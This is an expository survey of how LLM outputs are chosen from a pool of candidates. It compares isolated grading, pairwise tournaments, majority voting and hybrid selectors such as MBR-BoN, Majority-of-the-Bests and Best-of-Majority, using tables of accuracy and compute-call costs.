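Two proofs of the same statement rarely share much text, so majority voting, which counts matching answers, doesn't work. A proof can also reach a true conclusion through a false step, so checking the conclusion isn't enough. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used expert graders instead in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and three experts gave each of the 464 proofs a grade from 0 to 7, the usual scale at mathematical olympiads.

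Several selectors, all using o3, then chose from random subsets of the 16 proofs. The best was ProofGrader, which grades proofs one at a time using a reference solution and a marking scheme that lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. It grades each proof five times and uses the median.

When choosing among 16 candidates, ProofGrader selected proofs with an average expert grade of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for oracle selection. A binary grader, which only labelled each proof correct or incorrect and so couldn't rank those it accepted, selected proofs that averaged 2.48.

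Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the oracle. Recovery instead uses random choice as the baseline. In a companion dataset, single o3 proofs for 29 problems from 2025 averaged about 2.8 points. If we take that as a rough score for random choice, ProofGrader's recovery is about 74%.

The knockout and the round robin both beat random choice, but ProofGrader beat both at every pool size. Some of the comparison methods showed signs of decline in larger pools. Ma and colleagues suggest that the round robin might keep improving beyond 16 candidates, so the decline probably came mainly from the knockout. It could also be due to chance, since there were only 29 problems and each had only one possible pool of 16.

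### What the grader knew

Ma and colleagues don't say whether the tournament judges also received the reference solution and marking scheme, though this matters a great deal for the comparison. They print the prompts for their graders but none for the pairwise judges. They attribute ProofGrader's lead to a strong scoring function with rich context, which would make sense if the judges had no such context but doesn't establish that they lacked it.

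If the judges lacked this material, the experiment can't show that scoring proofs one at a time works better than comparing them, because only the grader was informed. If they had it, the result is good evidence that comparing proofs adds little once a grader has a detailed marking scheme. Even then, the two methods didn't evaluate proofs equally often, since ProofGrader graded every proof five times, while a knockout of 16 eliminates half the proofs after one match.

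The isolated grader was more accurate when it had the reference solution and the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues found that, on 435 other proofs written by o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a single o3 grade differed from the expert grade by an average of 0.96 points with both documents and 1.68 points without them.

The grader without context gave bad proofs 1.7 points more than the informed grader did and good proofs 0.8 points less, narrowing the gap between good and bad proofs by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. These errors could affect selection because they weren't uniform, whereas adding the same amount to every grade would leave the ranking unchanged. In the selection experiment, the grader without context did much worse than those with a marking scheme.

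Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the informed and uninformed graders disagreed most, and found that 80% had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. One proof relied on an inequality that fails for some of the values it has to cover. The uninformed grader gave it 7 points, and the informed grader gave it 1.

Neither grader saw a competing proof, yet polish still influenced the scores from the grader without reference material. The reference material helped, but ProofGrader still sometimes gave too many points to proofs whose structure followed the marking scheme even though their central claim was false.

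Open research questions, unlike competition problems, have no reference solution. The experts also used the same marking schemes as ProofGrader and could consult an AI-written assessment before grading, so some of ProofGrader's agreement with them may reflect shared guidance. When o3 was given a new marking scheme generated by the same model and prompt as the original, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16.

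### Comparing one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* gives the strongest evidence for comparison on checkable tasks. The method, APT for short, is a knockout in which five prompted judges decide each match:

1. Each judge compares the two answers on a single aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or calculation mistakes.
2. The judge sees the answers in both orders and may declare no preference. If its verdicts conflict, its vote goes to one of the answers at random.
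3. The answer with more votes advances, and a random choice breaks ties.

The tests used problems from two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of very hard academic questions), and two chess tasks. In one chess task, a model must name any legal destination for a given piece. In the other, it must find the best move, and a chess engine scores its answer in pawns, a measure of advantage. Smaller models judged the answers of Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2.

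APT was compared with three other methods of choosing from eight candidates: a majority vote, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the same aspect judges voting yes or no on each answer separately. APT scored highest in 14 of 15 combinations of task and generator, including all five with a third generator, Qwen3-8B. The exception was the legal-move task with Gemini-3.1-Pro, where the majority vote scored 99.0% and APT scored 98.7%.

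The next table adds a generic pairwise judge, which decides which answer is better. It votes five times per match in an otherwise identical knockout. Figures are percentages, except those for best chess moves, which are in pawns.

| Generator and task | Majority vote | Reward model | Aspects, isolated | Generic judge, pairwise | Aspects, pairwise (APT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, AIME | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
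| Gemini-3.1-Pro, HMMT | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, HLE | 48.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, legal chess move | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, best chess move | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.2, HLE | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
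| GPT-5.2, legal chess move | 52.7 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2, best chess move | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

Comparison alone doesn't explain APT's success. The generic pairwise judge beat the reward model in only three of the ten settings, tied in one and lost in six, although it was a general reasoning model with five votes per match. The isolated aspect judges beat it in nine of the ten settings.

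Comparison helped when the judges had specific aspects to assess. APT scored higher than the isolated aspect judges in all ten settings, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Across the eight settings measured in percentages, replacing the aspects with a generic question lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, while replacing comparison with isolated votes lowered it by 3.6.

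Some of that 3.6-point difference may come from coarse scores. Five yes/no votes give only six possible totals, so a pool of eight always contains ties. A judge that graded each aspect from 1 to 10 might do better while still seeing only one answer at a time. The experiment also didn't include a judge that scored answers one at a time without specific aspects to assess, so it can't show whether comparison helps that kind of judge.

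Asking the generic judge five times instead of once helped only a little. Five different questions make it more likely that some judges will check the part of the answer that is wrong.

In every task except HLE, one of the five judges has to pick the "more comprehensive and well-explained" answer, which could favour a long wrong solution over a short correct one. The other four judges can outvote it, but a badly chosen set of judging aspects could still bias the tournament.

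### Larger pools and other tournament formats

In a further comparison on pools of up to 16 candidates, APT, the isolated aspect judges and the majority vote all improved as N grew. APT matched or beat the other two at every N in eight of ten settings. These curves don't include the reward model, so they don't show whether its results improved or declined in larger pools.

The legal-move task with GPT-5.2 has enough published detail to calculate recovery. The table uses GPT-5.2's single-attempt accuracy, 57.3%, for random choice.

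| Selector, N = 8 | Accuracy (%) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.7 | −21% |
| Reward model | 58.3 | 4% |
| Generic judge, knockout | 61.7 | 19% |
| Aspects, isolated | 62.0 | 21% |
| Aspects, knockout (APT) | 70.0 | 56% |
| Aspects, Swiss system | 70.3 | 57% |
| Aspects, knockout with two losses allowed | 72.3 | 66% |
| Aspects, round robin | 75.7 | 81% |
| Oracle selection | 80.0 | 100% |

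At N = 16, APT's accuracy was 72.3% and the oracle's was 81.0%, for a recovery of 63%. APT's recovery did not fall when the pool doubled, although the rise from 56% corresponds to only a few of the 300 problems.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* concludes that the tournament format barely matters. The round robin is an exception, recovering 81% of the possible gain, compared with 56% for a knockout with the same judges and candidates. The judges picked the correct answer over a wrong one 87.9% of the time, so one mistake in a knockout could still eliminate the only correct answer. The round robin results cover only one task. On the best-move task with GPT-5.2, the ordinary knockout did slightly better than the Swiss system and the version that allows two losses.

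### One judge in three formats

Comparisons between selectors are easier to interpret when the same model judges in each format. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small judge models to write and run Python code while assessing answers. Each judge can grade one answer from 1 to 10, compare two, or pick the best from a longer list.

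For the selection test, four generators each wrote 16 answers to each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. The test also reused saved answers to the programming tasks of BigCodeBench and to IFEval, whose prompts contain rules that a program can check. Isolated scoring used a majority vote to break ties for the highest grade, while the other two formats used knockouts. The table shows how many problems were solved with each format, using the 8-billion-parameter judge trained without examples from a stronger model.

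| Generator and task | Problems | Single attempt | Majority vote | Isolated | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, AIME | 60 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | 60 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 27 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, AIME | 60 | 46 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 8B, AIME | 60 | 44 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B, BigCodeBench | 1,139 | 459 | 495 | 550 | 541 | 516 |
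| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 1,139 | 285 | 328 | 371 | 448 | 400 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, BigCodeBench | 1,139 | 358 | 401 | 472 | 473 | 446 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, IFEval | 541 | 425 | 436 | 438 | 465 | 450 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, IFEval | 541 | 446 | 457 | 459 | 476 | 472 |

Pairwise judging helped most with weak generators. On AIME, it solved 27 problems using answers from Qwen2.5-32B, while scoring each answer in isolation solved 10. With the two strong generators, the methods differed by only a few problems, and isolated scoring did slightly better on Qwen3-32B's answers.

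On AIME and IFEval, isolated scoring solved at most two more problems than the majority vote. This suggests that many candidates tied for the highest grade and that the tie was usually broken by majority vote. If so, the results show that a ten-point scale was too coarse, rather than that the judge needed to see a second answer.

On programming tasks, isolated scoring and comparison did about equally well with answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but comparison solved 77 more problems with answers from DeepSeek-Coder. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, isolated scoring did better on two of the three generators, including DeepSeek-Coder. The better format can therefore differ even between two judges trained in the same way.

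With the larger judge, picking from a longer list never beat pairwise judging. Only 1,461 of the 26,361 training examples used lists, so too little training on lists may be part of the reason. In the GenSelect experiments, QwQ-32B without further training did about equally well with groups of 2 and 16 candidates.

### Judge rankings and majority votes

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with a majority vote on a much larger scale in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They drew 81,390 pools of eight answers to 16,278 multiple-choice questions in science, medicine, logic and other subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers and, in a separate call, ranked the reasoning behind all eight without seeing the chosen options.

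A random answer was right 42.5% of the time, the majority vote 63.8% and the judge's first choice 69.0%. The judge beat the vote on all five benchmarks in the study. The study did not include a scorer that rated each answer separately, so it does not show whether comparing answers works better than scoring them one at a time.

In a separate test on about 11,200 questions, the judge's lead over the vote shrank from 13.5 percentage points at N = 2 to 0.8 at N = 14, and at N = 16 the vote led by 0.3. The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. A vote between two candidates is no better than random choice, so the lead at N = 2 reflects only the judge's accuracy.

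The share of correct candidates explains much of this pattern. When less than a quarter of the pool was correct, but at least one candidate was, the judge beat the vote by 40.1 points at N = 6 and by 20.8 at N = 16. When a quarter or more was correct, the vote won by 4.0 and 8.2 points, respectively. If the wrong candidates give different answers, the correct answer can win the vote with only a quarter of the pool. The judge then cannot improve on the vote, and it does worse if it picks a different answer.

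When only a minority of candidates are correct, a judge must recognise them to select one, and Ji and colleagues found that this is hardest when correct answers are rarest. They measured how often the judge ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one from the same pool. On questions where almost all of the generator's answers were wrong, it did so less than half the time. On questions where 14.7% of the answers were correct, its accuracy was halfway between chance and its highest level.

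The pattern remained when every pool contained exactly two correct and six wrong answers, so having more correct answers in the pool can't fully explain it. When a generator usually gets a question wrong, its wrong answers also seem harder to tell from right ones. This is a problem for knockouts, which improve with N only on questions where the judge favours the correct answer.

The choice of generator changed the comparison more than pool size did. With 16 candidates from another model, Mimo v2.5, that reasoned before answering, the vote was right 61.8% of the time and the judge 64.8%. Without reasoning, the vote fell to 20.3% and the judge to 57.7%.

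The sampling method may have caused part of that collapse. To get varied answers, Ji and colleagues suggested a different option in each prompt, which the generator was free to reject. A model that doesn't reason before answering may often defend the suggested option, which would spread its votes almost evenly. A vote over ordinary samples might have done much better.

On competition mathematics, PairJudge RM and GenSelect both still beat majority voting with 64 candidates, so the judge's lead doesn't always disappear by N = 16.

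### Why the results disagree

The quality of the scorer can matter more than the format. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 had an average grading error of 1.68 points without any reference material, while the older GPT-4o had an error of 2.20 even with the reference solution and marking scheme. ProofGrader's lead over the tournaments therefore applies to isolated scoring by a strong model with reference material. In the APT experiments, the isolated reward model had only 8 billion parameters and assessed solutions from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Its low scores are weak evidence of how a stronger reward model would perform.

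A judge can run code to check what it would otherwise have to guess. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. An untrained Qwen3-8B counted 23 in the first answer and 20 in the second, then picked the second. Their trained judge ran a program that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second answer wasn't all in capitals. Both judges saw the two answers together, so they differed only in how well they checked them.

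The advantage of pairwise judging over voting depends partly on how many candidates are correct. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote will usually return that wrong answer, but a knockout among eight candidates returns a correct one 57% of the time if the judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time. If 60% of the answers are correct and the errors are scattered, both methods do well, so neither can beat the other by much.

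Adding correct candidates doesn't help if the selection method doesn't choose them. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) translated science questions from GPQA into 16 other languages and combined a model's answers. With four randomly chosen languages, at least one of Qwen2.5-72B's answers was correct for 70.0% of the questions, compared with 65.9% for four attempts in English. But the majority vote was right 51.7% of the time with the mixed languages and 53.6% with English alone.

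A round robin in which each model judged its own answers didn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that the judges were biased by language, which was irrelevant to correctness in this task. Translating the questions made the candidate pools more varied and raised the best score that selection could reach, but it also added another difference between candidates that misled the judges.

The kind of task also affects how easily a judge can spot a mistake. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2, APT missed an available correct answer on only 1.3% of AIME problems and 1.1% of HMMT problems. On HLE, the pool contained a correct answer for 28% of the questions, but APT returned one for only 15.3%. A mathematical solution shows calculations that a judge can check line by line. A hard multiple-choice question may depend on a fact that the judge lacks, and a generator can choose the right option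 by luck and justify it with poor reasoning.

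## Selectors that combine scores, comparisons and agreement, and what each costs

Best-of-N can return an unusual answer that the reward model overrates, and a vote can return a mistake that many candidates share. Several selectors combine scores with agreement so that each signal can correct the other. Others combine scores with comparisons, mainly to break ties or reduce the number of judge calls.

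### Adding agreement to the reward

MBR-BoN deals with the lone high scorer. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, give each candidate the total

reward score + w × average similarity to the pool

and return the candidate with the highest total. With w = 0 this is best-of-N, and as w grows it approaches MBR.

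In the invented pool, best-of-N returned F, which resembles nothing else. The table shows what happens to the totals as w grows.

| Candidate | True quality | Reward score | Average similarity | Total, w = 2 | Total, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 2.34 | 3.00 |
| B | 6 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| C | 6 | 1.1 | 0.38 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| D | 5 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 2.50 |
| E | 3 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
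| F | 2 | 2.4 | 0.10 | 2.60 | 2.90 |

A starts 0.5 points behind F and gains 0.12 on it for each unit of w, so it overtakes F at w ≈ 4.2. But B passes A at about 3.9 and F at 4, so the selector switches straight from F to B and never picks A. Recovery rises from −1 to 0.33.

This protection can make the selection worse when F is absent. From the first five candidates, best-of-N returns A, with a recovery of 1, but MBR-BoN returns B for any w above 3.1, with a recovery of 0.17. No single w gives the best result for both pools.

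Jinnai and colleagues tested MBR-BoN with up to 128 answers per prompt from two small generators. They scored the selected answers with the reward model EurusRM-7B. The three reward models used for selection were weak, with rank correlations to Eurus of 0.32 to 0.40. MBR-BoN beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings.

In a separate test, its lead over best-of-N was largest with big pools and poor reward models. The lead disappeared when the reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons labelled the same way as the evaluator's training data.

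The best w ranged from 0.05 to 20, partly because reward models use different scales. For one reward model, the best w was 20 on every dataset. That was the largest value tried, so a larger one might have worked better. Ten prompts were enough to find a w with which MBR-BoN beat best-of-N. But Jinnai and colleagues used Eurus's scores both to choose w and to run the final test, which slightly favours MBR-BoN because best-of-N had no setting to tune.

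### Weighting the evidence by reward

*Optimal-policy MBR* changes the evidence instead. Ordinary MBR gives every sample equal influence, including poor ones. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, start from an imaginary generator that earns a high reward without moving too far from the real one. It produces each answer in proportion to

(the real generator's probability) × exp(reward / t)

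where a small t puts more emphasis on reward. Nobody can sample from this generator directly, but ordinary samples with weights exp(reward / t) can stand in for it. The score of candidate h is then

(sum of weight of y × u(h, y) over all samples y) / (sum of the weights)

Soft best-of-N uses the same weights to pick a candidate at random. Here the weights determine how much each reference counts, so a candidate can win by resembling highly rated answers even if its own score is modest. In the invented pool, F still wins at t = 1, but B wins at t = 2.

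Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested optimal-policy MBR on MATH-500 with five pairings of a generator and a reward model, using up to 256 samples. The reward models scored each step of a solution, and the selector averaged those scores. Of the two main alternatives, best-of-N did better with some pairings and a reward-weighted vote did better with others. Optimal-policy MBR usually matched or beat the better of the two.

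It did so partly by changing t. Most pairs used t = 0.1, so a solution scoring 0.9 counted 37% as much as one scoring 1. For a small generator with a much stronger reward model, t was 0.001, so a solution scoring 0.01 higher counted 22,000 times as much, which makes the method almost identical to best-of-N. These values came from a separate set of 500 problems, so a developer needs labelled problems to know which signal to trust.

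As the number of candidates, N, grows, the scores converge to those of MBR with the imaginary generator. This removes sampling noise, but the answer can still be wrong if the reward model scores a common mistake highly.

The weights can also determine when to stop sampling. A solution with a perfect score counts as one sample, weaker solutions count as fractions, and sampling continues until the total reaches a target. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, one version stopped after a single sample on all but about the hardest 15% of MATH-500 problems. On programming tasks, a reward model trained for mathematics gave low scores throughout, so the method required far too many samples.

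### Taking a vote among best-of-N winners

If someone draws a new pool for the same question, best-of-N may return a different answer. The correct answer might win in 55% of pools, in which case a single run is wrong almost half the time although the most frequent winner is right. *Majority-of-the-Bests*, from Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, estimates the most frequent winner from one pool:

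1. Score all N candidates.
2. Draw m of them at random, with replacement, and note the final answer of the highest scorer.
3. Repeat many times and return the answer that wins most often.

The repetitions can be replaced by a formula. Rank the candidates from lowest score to highest. The candidate at rank k wins a draw if all m picks have rank k or lower and at least one is k itself, which has probability

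(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

Adding these probabilities for all candidates with the same final answer gives that answer's share of the wins. The method needs no model calls beyond those that produce the N scores. It uses only the order of the scores, so there is no weight to tune between reward and agreement.

Each draw must be smaller than the pool. With m = N, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of draws and is selected in every one of those, so the result is the same as best-of-N. Setting m to the square root of N worked about as well as an automatic rule for choosing m.

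Rakhsha and colleagues tested all 30 combinations of three generators, two reward models and five benchmarks. With 128 candidates, the automatic version beat best-of-N in 23 combinations and tied it exactly in two. The table averages the six combinations for each benchmark.

| Benchmark, N = 128 | Average gain over best-of-N (points) | Range | Average gain over majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
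| MATH-500 | 6.6 | 2.5 to 11.4 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 3.6 | 1.1 to 5.3 | 6.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 6.1 | 1.5 to 7.7 | 8.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.4 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.9 | 2.2 |

With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, Majority-of-the-Bests beat best-of-N in 14 of 15 further combinations. A vote weighted by raw scores sometimes did better than Majority-of-the-Bests, but it was much less reliable. On CommonsenseQA, the weighted vote scored 36% with one pairing, while best-of-N scored 78%. Adding up raw scores can fail this way if many are negative, because a common answer then loses points each time it appears.

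Majority-of-the-Bests always fails on some questions that best-of-N sometimes gets right by chance. Rakhsha and colleagues analyse a true-or-false question in which correct answers score one point higher on average and the noise in the scores follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. If the generator is right 30% of the time and the pool is unlimited, best-of-N is right 54% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests is always right. When the generator's accuracy falls to 25%, best-of-N is still right 48% of the time, but Majority-of-the-Bests is always wrong.

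Small draws also make the selector less likely to pick rare correct answers. At N = 128, the square-root rule draws 11 candidates, so an answer that occurs once in the pool appears in only 8% of draws, however high its score.

### Discarding rare answers

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each final answer occurs, discards any answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward-model score.

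A short calculation shows why this helps. Let ε² again be the reward model's average squared error, as in Huang and colleagues' theory. An answer with share a and error Δ contributes a × Δ² to that average on its own, so

|Δ| ≤ ε / √a

The reward model can therefore make large errors only on rare answers. Suppose the correct answer has share 1/C, and set α to 3/(4C). In a large enough pool, the correct answer almost certainly survives and every surviving answer has a true share of at least 1/(4C). The reward model's error on a surviving answer is then at most 2ε√C, a bound that doesn't depend on N.

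With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.06 for any large pool. The worst-case shortfall of best-of-N grows like ε√N and, ignoring constants, reaches 1 at N = 10,000.

Di and colleagues call a selector *scaling-monotonic* if a sufficiently accurate reward model can make its shortfall as small as desired at every sufficiently large N. They prove that Best-of-Majority has this property and that best-of-N, majority voting and weighted majority voting lack it. A weighted vote can fail even with perfect scores. For example, a best answer that scores 1 and makes up 10% of the samples loses to an answer that scores 0.5 and makes up 30%.

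Despite its name, the property doesn't mean that accuracy rises with every extra candidate. The proof also sets α using the correct answer's share, which nobody knows in advance. If α is too high, a larger pool makes the correct answer more likely to be discarded.

In the experiments, Qwen3-4B generated the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them. Each solution then received the average score of all solutions with the same final answer, which makes even best-of-N less sensitive to a single overly high score. On MATH-500 with 500 candidates, best-of-N was right 83.6% of the time, the majority vote 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. Voting alone therefore achieved most of the gain over best-of-N.

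The difference was clearer on the harder problems of AIME 2024, with pools of 100 to 2,000 candidates. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, and the majority vote's accuracy stayed low. Best-of-Majority beat both from N = 200 onward and did not decline much.

Free-text answers rarely repeat exactly, but a similarity threshold can play the same role. In the invented pool, discarding every candidate with an average similarity below 0.2 removes E and F. A has the highest reward among the rest, whether or not F was in the pool. The filter succeeds where MBR-BoN failed because A only has to be typical enough to pass, and B gets no further credit for being more typical. The threshold still has to fall between 0.10 and 0.22, and in a real pool that range is unknown.

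### Scoring first and comparing the survivors

Graders that score candidates one at a time often give several of them nearly the same score. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, use comparison only for these near-ties. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, generated 200 solutions per problem and judged each one correct or incorrect 50 times. The share of "correct" verdicts became the solution's score. Solutions within 0.05 of the top score then went through a round robin of pairwise comparisons.

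| Selector, problems solved | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench mathematics (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote, N = 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Scores, then round robin, N = 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

These results come from single runs, and the AIME set has only 15 problems. Zhao and colleagues also tested scoring without the final round robin at different values of N. They counted only problems where the pool contained a correct solution but a vote did not select one. Accuracy on these problems rose as the pool grew, even though the grader had more wrong solutions to reject. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well written, and therefore easier to verify.

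One AIME problem shows how the other repairs can miss a rare correct answer. Only one of the 200 solutions gave the correct answer, 601, and it scored 0.98. The wrong answer 6 appeared 11 times with a score of 0.76, and the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times with a score of 0.36. The next table shows the result of applying each selector to these solutions, assuming that all solutions with the same answer have the score listed for that answer.

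| Selector | Setting | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 1 |
| Best-of-N | – | 601 (correct) |
| MBR-BoN, exact match | w = 0.5 | 601 (correct) |
| MBR-BoN, exact match | w = 2 | 1 |
| Optimal-policy MBR, exact match | t = 0.05 | 601 (correct) |
| Optimal-policy MBR, exact match | t = 0.1 | 6 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | m = 14 | 6 |
| Best-of-Majority | α = 1% | 6 |
| Scores, then round robin | within 0.05 of the top | 601 (correct) |

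The score filter keeps 601 because it ignores how often an answer appears. It would therefore also keep a lone wrong answer that scored 0.98, and if no other score came close, no round robin would follow to correct the mistake. Zhao and colleagues chose this problem as an example of successful scoring, so it can't show whether rare answers with high scores are more often right or wrong.

### Comparing first and scoring the survivors

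The order can also be reversed. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) uses a knockout to reduce large pools of mathematical proofs to a shortlist, then grades each remaining proof many times and returns the one with the highest average. The knockout removes most candidates with few calls, and the repeated grading makes the final choice less dependent on any single grade.

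In one test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A knockout narrowed these to 16, and the same model graded each one 32 times. This method returned a correct proof in half the runs, while the baseline, a GenSelect method without the extra computation, never did. The test used only one problem, chosen because it was at the limit of what the model could solve. On competition problems with numerical answers, combining a knockout with grading matched or beat a knockout alone and clearly beat majority voting.

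Mahdavi and colleagues also repeated Ma and colleagues' comparison on the same 29 problems, with 16 proofs each, and on a second set of 60 problems. They used two open models as judges and ran each setting eight times. Neither the round robin nor isolated grading was consistently better, and giving the judges a reference solution and a marking scheme did not help. The clear advantage of isolated grading in Ma and colleagues' study may therefore depend on the grader they used.

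The shortlist can't correct an error that the model makes in both stages. GPT-5 graded 48 proofs that all contained critical mistakes and accepted seven. Neither a majority vote over five verdicts nor a reference solution fixed this.

Agreement can also reduce the number of comparisons without being treated as evidence of quality. In competitive programming, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) groups programs that behave alike and puts one representative of each group through a fixed number of comparisons with randomly chosen groups. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of groups. The ranking depends on wins, so a mistake does not rank higher because many programs share it.

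### Counting the calls

The table lists how many scores, verdicts or utilities each selector needs. The last column shows the largest pool that fits a budget of 128 calls, counting every call equally and including one call to generate each candidate.

| Selector | Calls | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Largest N for 128 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring, one score each | N | 8 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
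| Knockout, one order | N − 1 | 7 | 15 | 63 | 64 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(N − 1) | 14 | 30 | 126 | 43 |
| Round robin, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 | 15 |
| Round robin, both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 240 | 4,032 | 11 |
| MBR, every utility from a judge | N(N − 1) | 56 | 240 | 4,032 | 11 |
| Scores, then round robin of the top four, both orders | N + 12 | 20 | 28 | 76 | 58 |

If the utility function is symmetric, MBR needs only half as many utilities. Majority-of-the-Bests needs the same N scores as best-of-N, and MBR-BoN needs both the scores and the utilities. PREPAIR adds one critique per candidate to a tournament. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* has several judges vote on each match, which multiplies the calls by the number of judges. With five judges voting once per match, a knockout takes 315 calls at N = 64, and showing each pair in both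 orders would double that.

A judge call can take far more compute than a reward-model call, because a judge may write pages of reasoning while a reward model outputs one number. Similarities can also take little compute, because an embedding model processes each answer only once and the rest is arithmetic. On one modest graphics card, Jinnai and colleagues needed 134 seconds to generate 128 answers, 0.1 seconds to score them and 2 seconds to compute all the similarities. If a judge computed the 16,256 utilities one at a time, at one second each, MBR on the same answers would take four and a half hours.

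Isolated scoring can also take many calls when each candidate is graded repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues collect 50 verdicts on each of 200 solutions, which takes 10,000 calls per problem before the round robin begins. Mahdavi and colleagues compared isolated grading with a round robin on 16 proofs and found them about equally accurate. Isolated grading used 32 verdicts per proof, or 512 calls, while the round robin used 120 calls, each covering two proofs.

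The advantage reverses in larger pools. For 256 proofs, a round robin takes 32,640 calls, grading each proof 32 times takes 8,192, and Mahdavi and colleagues' combination takes 752 (240 knockout matches and 512 grades). The combination takes longer to finish than you would expect from the call count, because each knockout round has to wait for the one before it, whereas isolated grades and round-robin matches can all run at the same time.
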